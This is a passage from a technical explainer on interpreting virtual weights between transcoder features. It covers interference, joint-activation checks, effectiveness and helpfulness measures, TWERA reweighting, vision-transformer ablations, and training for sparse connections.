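That is small compared with 1, but every target has 65,535 unwanted weights from each earlier layer. If they follow a normal distribution around zero, the largest will be about 0.09, and a real connection with a weight of 0.05 will rank below about 700 of them. The bound assumes that every target should have its own source. If many targets should respond to the same sources, the ideal matrix has a lower rank and needs less interference. The calculation therefore shows why a ranked list can fail, but it doesn't predict how bad a particular list will be.

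### Pairs that are never active together

To find out how common the problem is, Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features, spread evenly over the layers of the 18-layer model, that were active on addition prompts and appeared in attribution graphs. They computed every virtual weight into and out of these features, then checked whether the two features in each pair were ever active together across about 150 million tokens. If they never were, the source has probably never affected the target's activation.

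Many of the smallest weights were unused in this sense. In several size ranges, fewer than 10% of the pairs were ever active together. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile (the largest one in a million), a significant proportion of the pairs were unused, so a high-ranking connection may never matter.

Ameisen and colleagues call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because a sample can miss the rare tokens on which both features are active. But a source active on one token in a million should appear about 150 times in the sample. If its weight is large enough to activate the target by itself, the two should be active together most of those times, so never seeing them together is fairly strong evidence against the connection. The evidence is much weaker if the source appears only once or twice, or if it can activate the target only in combination with other features.

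Counting how often two features are active together can give the wrong answer when the weight between them is negative. A source that strongly inhibits its target will never be active at the same time as the target, because the inhibition works. A large negative weight between features that are never active together may therefore be interference or very effective inhibition, and counts of joint activation can't distinguish the two. One way to find out is to suppress the source on prompts where it is active and see whether the target becomes active. As with other direct effects, the target's pre-activation is nearly guaranteed to rise, so the experiment has to check whether it crosses the threshold and changes anything later in the model.

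### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Joint activation shows only that a weight could have had an effect. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson measure the effects of virtual weights in the one-layer transformer described earlier. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove the weight, so a negative value means that the weight makes the model's predictions worse on average.

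For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the score of an output token $j$, the two quantities are

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=\text{next}}\big].$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$, the averages are over the training text, and the last factor is 1 if $j$ is the actual next token and 0 otherwise.

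Suppose a weight raises a token's score by 1 whenever its source is active, and the token then has a probability of 0.1. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.065 when the token isn't next and raises it by 0.935 when it is, so the weight helps if the token comes next more than 6.5% of the time. If other inputs push the probability down to 0.0001, even a large weight that is wrong can do almost no harm. In this example, the harm each time the token isn't next shrinks to about 0.00006, and the effectiveness falls from 0.045 to 0.00005.

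Turner, Wu and Batson found a weight of this kind while studying how the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. But its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from the same token, because other paths outweigh it. When they sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and sensible upper-case endings replaced it. The correct "E" came second, behind "T", which is more common after "IN".

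This is clearer evidence of interference than the list for the game feature. The path runs from a token to an output score without passing through the transcoder, so badly chosen features can't explain the result.

Large weights aren't always misleading, however. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to an East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. For a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights are to Arabic tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these tokens down, but some harmful weights stay near the top, mixed with helpful ones.

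Effectiveness can also reveal useful inhibition. One feature is active on line breaks in code, yet its direct weight from the line-break token is small, and its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. The attention heads supply similar input on both kinds of token. The negative weights raise the attention input required to activate the feature on other whitespace, so it stays inactive there. Turner, Wu and Batson detect such effects by removing the weight and recomputing whether the feature would cross its threshold. A score that considers only active targets would not count the effect of these weights.

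In all six families, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. The most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw size separated helpful from harmful weights less consistently.

Turner, Wu and Batson then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The loss is in nats, units based on the natural logarithm, and the complete model's loss is about 4.9 nats lower than that of random guessing.

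| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the weights with the smallest raw values did more damage at every level. So most of the virtual weights in this model are dispensable, but discarding 85% still leaves about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, if only slightly. Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that better filtering alone won't produce a sparse description in terms of these tokens and features, but that a different set of basic units might.

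The results don't apply directly to $V_{st}$ in a large model. A one-layer model has no weights between transcoder features, and both measures take too much compute to calculate for every weight in a frontier model.

### Reweighting by joint activation

A cheaper correction is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text. The expected residual attribution described earlier does this with the source's average activation while the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA),

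$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\;V_{st},$$

which gives more importance to tokens on which the target is strongly active, since weak activations are often polysemantic. For the game-name feature, it kept the two sensible connections and removed many unrelated ones. But the statistic can overwhelm the weight. If a source has an average activation of 20 when the target is active, a virtual weight of 0.01 gets a score of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 gets zero if the features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights ranked highly for this reason. TWERA also handles inhibition badly, because successful inhibition keeps the product $a_s a_t$ at zero. A careful report therefore gives the raw weight next to the reweighted one and lists large negative weights separately.

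### Ablations in vision transformers

Chen and colleagues tested whether reweighting finds features that a model needs. They trained CLTs on three vision transformers: CLIP (trained on images with captions), DINO (trained on images alone), and a model trained on ImageNet labels. Their score, which is simpler than TWERA, is the virtual weight multiplied by the fraction of cases in which both features are active. For each of 50 random ImageNet classes, they took the ten upstream features with the highest scores, replaced each feature's activation with its average, and measured how often the model still recognised the class. They also tried choosing features by raw weight, by joint activation alone, and at random.

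| Features ablated | CLIP | DINO | ImageNet-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top by raw virtual weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top by joint activation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top by weight × joint activation | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined score did best in all three models. Ablating a feature that is seldom active can't do much damage, so any score that favours frequently active features has an advantage, which makes the comparison with joint activation alone important. In CLIP, ablating features chosen by joint activation alone lowered accuracy by 0.10, and ablating those chosen by the combined score lowered it by 0.38, so the virtual weights contribute information. The differences are much smaller for DINO. The raw-weight result for CLIP needs some caution, since accuracy fell by 0.12 but ablating random features raised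 it by 0.06.

These ablations test features rather than connections. Ablating a feature removes all its effects, including those through attention and on features outside the circuit. A large drop in accuracy means the ranking found important features, but an individual weight could still have the wrong size or sign.

Chen and colleagues also use the pairs that reweighting discards. If a feature has a large weight to the main feature for a class but is seldom active on images of that class, they take it as a sign that the model has learned a shortcut. For the ImageNet-trained model, this method connected "graffiti" to freight cars and "bird feeder" to hummingbirds, two shortcuts that earlier research had also found. But interference can also produce a large weight between features that are seldom active together. The earlier research makes these two examples convincing, but we can't infer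 from them how many of the other selected pairs are real shortcuts. To check a new pair, one could test the model on images that contain the supposed shortcut without the object and see whether it predicts the class.

### Training for sparse connections

One can train the transcoders to have fewer connections instead of filtering the weights afterwards. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* adds a mask of zeros and ones to each matrix of virtual weights. The mask is trained along with the transcoder, and a penalty keeps the number of ones low, so each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. The masked matrix is no longer a product of an encoder and a decoder matrix, so the limit on its rank doesn't apply and unwanted weights can be exactly zero. The paper describes its preliminary results as moderately encouraging. Memory is a problem because a mask has an entry for every pair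 of features. The paper suggests computing only the weights between active features, but then the masked network can't run by itself, because it needs the ordinary transcoder to determine which features are active. A more radical approach is to train the language model itself with mostly zero weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) reports that this produces circuits that hold across inputs and are often simple, down to individual neurons. But Turner, Wu and Batson cite a replication by Drori in which such circuits were small and interpretable yet sometimes unfaithful to the model's computation, so a short list of connections still has to pass the downstream test.

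### Matching the claim to the check

Some checks in this section support much stronger claims about a virtual weight than others. The following table shows what each check supports.

| Result | What one can say |
|---|---|
| $a_s V_{st}$ matches the edge without attention | The code computes the weight correctly for these transcoders |
| Steering the source changes the target | Hardly more than that, since the result is nearly forced |
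| Steering the source changes a feature beyond the target by the predicted amount | The original model passes the effect on, at least on the prompts tested |
| The strongest connections suggest a meaning for the target | There is a hypothesis to test on text that the analyst hasn't seen |
| The two features are never active together | A positive weight is probably unused if the source is common; a negative one may be interference or inhibition |
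| Removing the weight raises the loss | The weight is helpful on this distribution of text |
| Ablating the top-ranked features lowers accuracy | The ranking finds features that matter, though individual weights may be wrong |
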